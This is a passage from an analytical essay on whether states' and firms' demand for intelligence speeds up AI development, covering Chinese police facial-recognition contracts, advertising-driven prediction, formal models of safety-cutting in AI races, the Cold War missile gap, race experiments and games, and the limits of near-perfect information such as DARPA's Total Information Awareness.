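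This finding is less secure than the one about purchases. It is statistically significant in only some versions of the calculation, and the margins of error for police AI and other public AI overlap. Police departments also chose how much AI to buy, so the heavy buyers may have differed from the others in some other way that kept people at home. A reduction of a quarter also doesn't amount to control. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) commentary *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how the 2022 protests against China's pandemic lockdowns grew for months despite extensive surveillance and censorship.

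The important result for the acceleration claim is that suppliers released more software after winning politically motivated police contracts. Beraja and colleagues call a contract politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. In the two years after its first such contract, a firm released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops that want to recognise visitors. Before the contract, these firms had not been releasing software any faster than others. After it, they also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, although very few of them exported at all.

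Some of this gain might come from having any government customer. Police suppliers still released nearly 10 more products than firms that won contracts from other public bodies after similar unrest. But when the researchers controlled for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to about four and could have been due to chance. It was statistically significant, though, when they used the weather to predict unrest. They argue that controlling for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure, because money is one way a contract helps. Police contracts from calmer places increased commercial software output by roughly as much as those from places with more unrest. Unrest may therefore determine how many contracts the police sign without making each one better for innovation.

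### Data as a subsidy

Companies that supply the police receive footage as well as money. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tried to separate the effects of the two in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. A police contract can help a firm's commercial work, because images of faces and algorithms trained on them can also be used in products for shops, but it can hurt that work by taking up engineers' time. In their model, the effect on commercial products is the direct benefit of the data, plus any gain from learning to handle large datasets, minus the loss from diverting staff and replacing private data, so the total could be negative.

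They compared only police contracts, so every firm had a police customer. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median when it signed, and data-scarce if it had fewer. Over three years, firms whose first contract was data-rich released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms whose first contract was data-scarce, a rise of 20.2 percent, and 2.9 more products for government, a rise of 51.9 percent. Firms with data-scarce contracts also released nearly six more commercial software products on average after signing. So richer data added to a gain that came mostly from other things, perhaps including growth that would have happened anyway.

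To test other explanations, the researchers allowed for the value of the contract, the wealth of the prefecture and the tasks involved, and the difference remained. It also remained when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, and firms working for governments in their home province, where political connections would matter most. The same was true among subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, so winning another would do little for their reputation.

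Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, questioned an earlier version's use of cameras per head. If Harbin had 100,000 cameras for 10.6 million people and Daqing had 50,000 for 2.9 million, Daqing's contracts would count as richer in data, although Harbin would have twice as many cameras. The published version defends the measure on the grounds that software learns more from repeated images of the same face, and reports that total camera counts lead to the same result. Her other objection is that prefectures that use cameras heavily might be better at spotting promising firms. This is harder to answer because the paper's main check looks for faster growth before the contract, and such firms need not have been growing faster by then.

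She also noticed that commercial and government software increased at the same pace, as if firms could put police data to commercial use immediately. Either the data is very easy to share between the two kinds of software, or the two kinds are hard to tell apart. The second explanation is plausible because both studies used an algorithm to sort products by their descriptions, and it identified the intended customer correctly only about 72 percent of the time.

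No independent team appears to have repeated either analysis. A later paper by the same four economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues), finds that China is unusually strong in exporting surveillance AI and that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy it. Foreign governments therefore add to the demand from Chinese police.

The studies make a good case that a state's demand for information can increase the output of the firms that serve it, but they do not show that it speeds up AI. *AI-tocracy* says that the new products it studied are generally small inventions. Chinese firms took the top four places in an American government test of facial-recognition accuracy, but nobody has traced that to police contracts. The researchers found no harm to other facial-recognition firms, although they could not see whether the contracts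 drew people and money out of other fields. In Laursen's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, one of the researchers, Noam Yuchtman, says that an economy devoted to tools of repression may neglect other technologies, though footage might also improve related ones, such as vision for self-driving cars.

The police in these studies were also acting against their own citizens rather than a rival state, so the studies support the claim that demand leads to innovation but offer little evidence on whether two rival states drive each other to spend more. The contracts end in 2019, before general-purpose language models became commercially important. Those models learned mainly from text and code that companies gathered from the internet and from books, which street cameras don't provide.

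### Firms that sell predictions

Companies have also competed for information, and this has probably done far more to advance AI. A search engine or social network earns money by predicting what its users will do. Suppose one advertiser offers $2 per click and another offers $1, but 1 percent of users would click on the first advertisement and 3 percent on the second. If advertisers pay what they bid, showing the first earns an average of 2 cents and showing the second earns 3. A company that wrongly expects both to get the same number of clicks will show the first and earn a cent less each time. Over a billion showings, it would lose $10 million, which could pay many engineers to improve its predictions.

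Advertisers move their budgets to whichever company predicts best, so each company has to keep up with the others. This is an information race, and like Hirshleifer's speculation, it partly just moves money around, since one shop may win a customer from another. In 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $265 billion from advertising, three-quarters of its revenue, and Meta got almost all of its revenue that way.

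Much of the technology behind today's models came from these companies. Google paid for the research on the transformer. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its data centres, so it designed a chip for neural networks instead. It now trains its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) on later versions of that chip. Meta's engineers wrote PyTorch, free software that most AI researchers use to build their models. The need for prediction led these companies to fund laboratories and gave researchers problems on which a small improvement was worth a great deal, though it wasn't the reason for every one of these projects.

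Financial firms' demand for intelligence has both helped and harmed AI development. Liang Wenfeng's Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, used machine learning to predict share prices and assembled about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips to do it. In 2023 Liang used the fund's money and experience to found DeepSeek, a general AI laboratory whose *open-weight* models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) became some of the strongest available. Thirty years earlier, the American hedge fund Renaissance had hired Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, two leaders of IBM's pioneering work on statistical translation. After joining, they made a great deal of money and stopped publishing their research.

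It is hard to say how much of today's spending is still meant to obtain information, because companies don't report it separately and sell the same model to a trader who wants a forecast and to an office that wants its invoices processed. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about a quarter of messages to ChatGPT on its consumer plans were requests for information. But most such questions, like how long to boil an egg, involve no rival, so the user gains nothing if other people don't know the answer.

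The laboratories' larger ambition is to automate work. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Investors who expect such systems to be built hope to capture a share of the money now paid in wages, which is far more than the world spends on advertising. Firms' demand for prediction plausibly brought deep learning forward by some years in the 2000s and 2010s, but the prospect of automating work is now enough to sustain investment without that demand.

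### Who pays for today's models

In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for AI in national security, each worth up to $200 million. At about the same time, OpenAI said its revenue was running at $10 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon paid OpenAI the full $200 million within a year, that would equal about 2 percent of that revenue.

Intelligence agencies could be spending more on AI in secret. Congress gave American civilian and military intelligence about $106 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, and the government doesn't publish how much went to AI. But most of the money pays for staff, satellites and other work. If 5 percent went to AI, that would be about $5 billion. In October 2025, Alphabet alone expected to spend $91 billion to $93 billion that year on capital investment, mainly servers and data centres. To match that, the agencies would have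 to spend almost nine-tenths of their budget. The comparison is rough, because Alphabet also uses its data centres to run YouTube and rent computing to other companies.

Some defence contracts are larger. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its contract for Maven, a system that uses AI to find targets in images and other data, to nearly $1.3 billion. The same year, the US Army signed an agreement with the software company Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. These contracts mainly pay for software that connects data, maps and existing models, so they may make an army far better at using AI without making the underlying models more capable.

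China's armed forces also buy commercially developed AI. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites procurement records, compiled by Cheung and Lau, in which the Chinese military asked for tools based on DeepSeek during the second half of 2025. These records show what officials ordered, not how much anyone used it. Even so, the military clearly became a customer after a hedge fund had paid for the model.

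Commercial revenue and investment therefore drive the frontier today. Intelligence services could still play a narrower role by paying for models that run on secure networks or resist tampering, and by supporting small companies before they have ordinary customers, as the CIA's investment fund did with Palantir in the 2000s. Their funding would matter more if commercial funding ran out, because governments can keep paying for a technology that makes no profit.

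### The CIA and the NSA as customers

The NSA used machine learning long before chatbots. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe a system called RHINEHART that let analysts search intercepted speech for keywords in the mid-2000s. The NSA records far more conversations than its staff can listen to, so it had good reason to buy speech recognition, a technology it had helped create through decades of government research.

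The agencies came to language models later. By 2024 thousands of analysts across American intelligence were using OSIRIS, the CIA's summarising tool. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said the tool relied on several commercial models and that the agency did not want to commit to one. In the same year Microsoft gave intelligence agencies a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet. In 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for national security customers, adapted to work with classified material.

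Microsoft's arrangement also shows why the data channel is weaker in America than in Chinese facial recognition. Its isolated model could read the agencies' files but was not trained on them, to keep secrets out of the model. Suppliers learn which features their government customers want, but they can't use the secret files to improve the products they sell to everyone else. An agency could train its own model on its secrets, but only the agency would benefit from the better intelligence tool.

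Outsiders can't see how far adoption has gone. A 2024 inventory lists over 2,000 uses of AI by American federal agencies, but it leaves out classified ones, and *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* notes that auditors have found substantial underreporting even among the uses it is meant to cover. A secret programme that was years ahead in general AI would be hard to hide completely, because it would need scarce chips, a lot of electricity and some of the few people who know how to train such models. A smaller advance, in one method or one kind of data, could stay hidden for a long time, as Colossus did.

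Officials have often cited foreign rivals as a reason to move faster on AI. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and urged the intelligence agencies to adopt it faster. Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced a new AI security centre in 2023 and said that Americans should not take their lead for granted. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 directed national security agencies to use AI more, because otherwise the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". Ewbank has likewise called for reaching general AI before China does.

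These statements may speed up AI development in ways that would not appear in any contract. The 2024 memorandum also directed officials to make it easier to build power supplies and data centres for AI, and the Trump administration went further in July 2025 with a plan called *Winning the Race* and an order to speed up permits. If a large data centre opens a year sooner as a result, fear of a rival has brought more capable models closer, even though commercial investors paid for the building. But the same fear has led the US government to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which slows developers there. Officials who talk of winning also usually mean the economy and the armed forces as well as intelligence. Nobody has measured how much time the faster permits save, or how much of that is due to competition over secrets.

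## How knowledge of rivals changes the race

Governments and companies that compete to build AI also want to know who is ahead and by how much. American leaders pressed on with the atomic bomb during the Second World War partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. This suggests that better intelligence about a rival can slow a race, but formal models show that it can also speed one up, because a team that learns its rival is close behind may start to hurry.

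In these models, a team moves faster by skipping safety work. This is relevant to the acceleration claim because a laboratory that drops a month of testing can release its model a month sooner.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or *enmity*, is how much the team minds a rival's win. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins,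 and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and *e* is 0.5. The stronger team wants to be as careful as it can while still winning. If it chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.1, and the weaker team could overtake it with any safety level below 0.5. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.5 to the weaker team and accepting defeat 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it would overtake. If the stronger team chose 0.6 instead, the weaker team would have to cut its safety below 0.3 to win. That would be worth slightly less than 0.3 and accepting defeat 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the weaker team would have no reason to try.

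More generally, if the leader's safety is *s* and the gap in capability is Δ, the weaker team can win only with a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It will accept defeat as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, so its safety is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a gap of 0.3, safety is 0.6 when *e* is 0.5 and 0.3 when *e* is 1. The greater enmity raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent, even though neither team's capability has changed. A smaller gap also lowers safety. If the weaker team's capability were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the leader's safety at *e* = 0.5 would fall to 0.2.

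The paper compares this with two cases in which the teams know less. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. A team can gain at most 1 by dropping its precautions, which can decide the race when μ is small but is usually too little to outweigh differences in capability when μ is large.

In one of these cases, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Two such teams have an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/2*e*, again capped at 1. In the other case, each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), so the weakest teams take the most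 risk.

For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak, because otherwise the stronger, more careful team wins. When both capabilities are known, the winner is reckless whenever the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. Two teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close in capability, and the difference grows with μ. Once μ is large, doubling it cuts the risk to about a quarter if capabilities are private, but only to about half if they are public.

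The abstract's claim that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other is too broad. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 1, the danger falls from 56 to 42 percent when the teams learn each other's capabilities. The paper notes this exception and suggests that teams should share more when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, and otherwise keep their knowledge to themselves.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that research groups in 2013 were close to not knowing their own capability, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now run their models on the same tests, so they know far more about how they compare with their rivals.

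### When luck also matters

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it leads by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of that model but added luck. Two states compete, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance (its capability minus its safety):

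chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)).

Here exp is the exponential function, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how much a small lead matters. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 2, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 88 percent if *m* is 20. If *m* is infinite, the leader always wins, as in the earlier model.

Decisiveness depends on how well researchers understand what they are trying to build. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra laboratory would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast how long the work would take, and they increased their spending enormously.

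Learning about a rival can make a state more or less careful. If the states discover that they are far apart, the leader can be careful without much risk of being overtaken, and the other state sees that cutting corners probably won't help it. If they discover that they are close, each may think that one more shortcut could win the race.

How much safety close rivals give up depends on *m*, which is low when luck matters a great deal. If two states are level and one gives up 0.1 of safety, its chance of winning rises by 38 percentage points when *m* is 20, but by only 5 points when *m* is 2. The smaller gain may not justify the extra risk of disaster, so even close rivals stay careful when *m* is low. But if each state knows only its own capability, a weak one is still tempted to take risks, and with luck it sometimes wins. Public knowledge is therefore safer than private knowledge when *m*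 is low and can be more dangerous when *m* is high.

In the paper's main example, where *e* is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only when *m* is above 6, a threshold specific to this example. For the same values of *e* and μ, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public, so the two kinds of knowledge become equally dangerous again as luck disappears. In both papers, complete ignorance is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, and enmity makes a race more dangerous.

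Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology refines an existing one. Frontier developers mostly enlarge and refine methods they all know, so *m* may be fairly high. But the lead has passed back and forth among them, which suggests that luck matters too.

Both basic models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues also included harm from the loser's technology, the danger rose regardless of what the states knew. Each state then gets less benefit from its own precautions, because its rival can still cause a disaster. The loser also tends to be the weaker and more reckless of the two.

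A state that learns it is far behind doesn't always give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a dangerous technology, finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model, a larger gap reduces the danger when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high.

States in these models also correctly judge how capable a rival might be, even if they don't know exactly how capable it is. Real governments may be badly wrong, sometimes because a rival has deceived them. *Racing to the Precipice* and the 2023 model also give each team a single decision, whereas real rivals keep watching each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh on how the speed of this monitoring affects a race between two firms. But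 *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models whether self-interest could lead states to stop racing, leaves it to future research to study uncertainty about the size of the gap.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of ICBMs as early as 1959. Other American services thought the number was much lower. The Air Force had an interest in a high estimate because it would operate most of the missiles that America built in response.

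President Eisenhower doubted that the United States was falling behind, partly because U-2 spy planes had not found large numbers of Soviet missiles. But the planes had photographed only part of the country, and he could not cite their pictures without admitting to the flights. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In August 1960, the first successful American spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true figures for that year at 4 Soviet missiles and 40 American ones. In an earlier version of their paper, they also write that Khrushchev acknowledged his claims had been a bluff.

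They treat the missile gap as an example of private information, in which the Americans believed they were weak and so took risks they might have avoided if the Soviet Union had revealed its real strength. The fear did grow while information was poor, and better information ended it. But the American estimate was false, not just uncertain, and neither model includes a rival that bluffs or an air force that exaggerates.

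The arms race also continued after the United States learned in 1961 that the missile gap was in its favour. By 1965 it had more than a thousand ICBMs. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. American analysts could count launchers in satellite images, but they could not see how many more the Soviet Union meant to build. Similarly, the United States kept working on the atomic bomb after it learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one.

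The Soviet Union kept competing after it was publicly known to be behind in the nuclear arms race. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States had the stronger nuclear forces. The next year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think one of his aims was to make up for his shortage of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. This fits *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which very hostile rivals may take more risks when the gap between them is large.

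The case is a limited test for AI because it soon became an arms race rather than a technology race. The launch of Sputnik is a closer parallel. The Americans learned from it that the Soviet Union was further along than they had thought, and they launched their own satellite less than four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that its predictions can come true but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

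### How people behave in experiments and games

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which puts frontier language models through the same race, Unsafe earned 1.4 more in each round, whatever the other player did. But it also increased the player's chance of a setback after winning, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Once five rounds had been played, the race had a one in five chance of ending after each round.

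The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind rather than ahead. The paper takes its title from the second pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker because it was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. The experiment also can't show whether ignorance of rivals' progress is safer, since everyone could follow the race. A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the formal models harms everyone.

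Role-playing games are less controlled than the formal models, but they allow spying, lying and attacks, which the models leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build AI that could transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 sessions included someone who worked on AI or was training to. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose their research and policies without knowing what the others are doing, and they can keep their choices secret. Dice help determine whether an attack succeeds and whether the final AI is safe.

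When all the research was public, the companies almost always began to race. Secrecy didn't prevent racing, because teams stole one another's models and methods in most games, and players who thought they were winning often discovered late that a rival had caught up. In quite a few games, the team in second place learned of the leader's progress from published research or spying, then attacked the leader to stop it finishing. In both formal models, a weaker team can respond to a stronger one only by cutting its own safety, so both models may understate the danger of revealing a large gap.

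The facilitators offered nearly every team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat.

These results are suggestive at best. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper with one colleague. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also meant the game to make players aware of catastrophic risks, and deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality. The teams' victory conditions and their knowledge that the game will soon end both encourage a last-minute dash. Most of the sessions took place in Britain, the United States and Europe, so the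 behaviour of the "Chinese" teams mainly shows how Western players imagine China.

### Does talk of a race create one?

If a government races because it believes its rivals are racing, a false belief may be enough to start the race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) and warned that describing AI as a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make it harder for countries to cooperate, even before a real race had begun. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the United States and China were racing to reach superintelligence, and that repeating the claim could start such a race.

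In the formal models, officials raise *e* if they persuade themselves that a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. In the example with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 on both sides halves the leader's safety, although the gap has not changed. Officials who claim that victory is near may also make a race seem more decisive than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that believing hype about rapid and certain progress could increase the danger for this reason.

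Talk of a race also helps those who want something from their government, much as claims of a missile gap helped the Air Force. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI cited competition from China when it asked the US government to protect AI companies from state laws. A company can make such an argument sincerely and still exaggerate the threat.

The main reply is that the rivals really are investing. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In February 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years, and its chief executive said the company's main goal was artificial general intelligence. Liang Wenfeng has named the same goal for DeepSeek. If American officials stopped talking about a race, these companies would still have customers to win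 and competitors at home. A government that ignored its rivals could also repeat the mistake of the American delegates who turned down safer codes in 1930.

Investment alone doesn't show what a rival is trying to achieve. Alibaba's three-year budget is smaller than the amount Alphabet expected to spend in 2025. The Chinese government's main AI policy that year, "AI Plus", set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI. It contains much less about being first to superintelligence. There is good evidence of a commercial race among companies in both countries, but much weaker evidence that China's leaders see AI as a contest that only one country can win. American officials who assume China's leaders see it that way may spend more and take fewer precautions than the facts justify. Chinese officials could then cite the American response as proof that the race is real.

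### How far behind is China?

American officials have given very different impressions of how far China trails the United States in AI. In its annual threat assessment of March 2025, the ODNI wrote that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This described China's goal but not how close China was to reaching it. In June 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that China was perhaps three to six months behind. In September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones and found that the best American model did better on almost every test. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the American model solved over 20 percent more of the tasks.

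Both statements can be true, because a country can be a few months behind and still do much worse on difficult tasks. But they could lead to different decisions. Someone who hears "three to six months" may conclude that any delay would lose the race, while someone who reads the test results may think there is time to be careful.

Estimates of China's ability to make AI chips have varied even more. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. In December, Bloomberg reported that White House officials thought Huawei would be able to make a few million in 2026. Growth in production may explain some of the gap, but it would have to be at least tenfold in a year. Both estimates also suited American policy at the time. The low one suggested that export controls were working, and the high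 one helped to justify allowing Nvidia to sell China more powerful chips, since China would soon have plenty of its own.

AI progress is harder to observe than missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show which chips are inside or what they are computing. American officials can test DeepSeek's open-weight models thoroughly, but not the model the company is training now. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* accounts for this in its model of AI competition by assuming that rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay.

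Published figures can mislead as well. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run for one of its models cost about $5.6 million, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments. After the company released a stronger model on 20 January 2025, many investors concluded that China had nearly caught up at a fraction of the cost, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Some commentators called it another Sputnik moment. But it is hard to show that the shock made American companies build faster, because OpenAI and its partners had already announced plans on 21 January to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

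The model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows how a wrong estimate of a rival's capability could change both the risk of disaster and who wins. Suppose again that the leader's capability is 0.9, its rival's is 0.6 and *e* is 0.5. If the leader wrongly believes that its rival has reached 0.8, it will choose a safety level of 0.2 when 0.6 would have been enough to win, and the chance of disaster will be 80 percent instead of 40. Now suppose that the rival has reached 0.8 but the leader thinks it is still at 0.6. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.6, and a rival that sees the mistake can win with a safety level of almost 0.5. The chance of disaster is then about 50 percent, instead of the 80 percent it would have been if the leader had known the truth, but the leader loses. A government that fears losing more than it fears an accident therefore has a reason to assume that its rival is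 close, even when the evidence is weak.

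## What near-perfect information would be, and what limits it

American officials disagree about how many AI chips Huawei makes, even though few companies attract more attention from foreign intelligence. An actor with near-perfect information would know that number and what Huawei's engineers planned to do next. The monopoly claim assumes that AI can give an actor this much information.

### Five components

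Near-perfect information has five components. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant facts that an actor collects, and *accuracy* is how much of what it collects is true. *Speed* is how soon it learns of an event. *Interpretation* means working out what the facts mean, and *prediction* means working out what will happen next. An actor can be excellent at some of these and poor at others.

Israel had good coverage of Hamas before the attack of 7 October 2023. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Israeli intelligence had obtained a copy of the attack plan at least a year earlier. Months before the attack, an analyst reported that a Hamas training exercise matched the plan. Egypt warned that something big was coming, and on the last night the security services saw dozens of Israeli SIM cards become active. CSIS concludes that only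 the interpretation failed, because officials had already decided that Hamas would not attack and fitted each new fact to that belief.

People can also act precisely on a mistaken belief. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs landed exactly where the CIA had told the pilots to aim. Its officers had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away, but they located it wrongly on a map, and the databases that should have exposed the error did not show the embassy's new address.

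High-frequency traders are very fast, but what they learn in a few microseconds does little to help them predict next month. Even someone who predicts events correctly may not be able to control them. American intelligence foresaw Russia's 2022 full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the US government published much of what it knew. CSIS points out that the disclosures helped rally Ukraine's allies but did not deter Russia.

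### Dominant battlespace knowledge

The American officers who hoped in the 1990s for near-complete knowledge of the battlefield wanted all five components at once. Admiral William Owens, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, thought a commander would soon be able to see nearly everything of military importance in a square 200 nautical miles on each side, at any hour and in any weather. He wrote the introduction to *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (edited by Libicki and Johnson, 1995), a National Defense University collection of papers on the idea.

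Libicki (1997), in *Information Dominance*, explained where such an advantage would come from. Commanders would know where all their forces were and could give them orders without delay. Intelligence would locate enemy equipment in real time, precisely enough to destroy it with one shot. Information warfare would confuse the enemy's systems. The advocates knew that seeing the battlefield would not be enough. The publisher's description of a reprint, *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (2002), says that American forces might soon see "almost everything worth seeing" and raises the question of how they would understand it and act on it.

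In the wars that followed, the information available fell far short of this hope. In Kosovo, Serbian troops hid their vehicles and put out decoys, including fake tanks. NATO estimated after the war that it had hit 93 tanks. *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that US Air Force investigators had searched the ground and found only 14 wrecked tanks, though the Pentagon stood by the higher figure.

In April 2003 an American battalion captured a bridge over the Euphrates near Baghdad. Its commander, Ernest Marcone, later told *Technology Review* that he had received almost no useful information about the enemy. He had heard that one Iraqi brigade was on its way, and three attacked that night. Headquarters further back often had better information, but units at the front had moved out of range of their data links. The battalion won anyway, because its tanks and air support were far superior. Over the next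 few years American forces struggled against Iraqi insurgents, whom they could not tell apart from civilians even with excellent cameras.

An opponent can also avoid giving off the signals that sensors look for. In an American war game in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sent his orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them. He then sank 16 American ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do.

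### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, DARPA applied a similar ambition to civilian life. Its Total Information Awareness programme began in 2002 under John Poindexter, a former national security adviser. It was based on the idea that terrorists must travel, communicate and buy things before they attack, and that these activities leave a recognisable pattern in records. *TIA Gets New Name, Old Questions Persist* (Carlson, 2003) describes a system that would combine data search, pattern recognition and collaboration software for analysts. Analysts could have used it to search for the pattern across many databases, including commercial ones, instead of starting from a named suspect.

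The programme met opposition from both left and right. The columnist William Safire called it a "supersnoop's dream", and its official seal, an eye on top of a pyramid gazing at the globe, added to the criticism. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, Congress passed a measure by Senator Ron Wyden in January 2003 that barred the programme's use against Americans and demanded a report within 90 days. That March, *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a Congressional Research Service (2003) report for members of Congress, listed technical feasibility and privacy among the matters for them to examine.

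In May, DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) changed the programme's name from Total Information Awareness to Terrorism Information Awareness. According to Nextgov's *TIA report addresses privacy concerns* (2003), the agency said the old name had led some people to think the programme would compile dossiers on citizens. Congress cut off the money for most of the programme in September. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) examined the programme's safeguards in December, when little of it was left.

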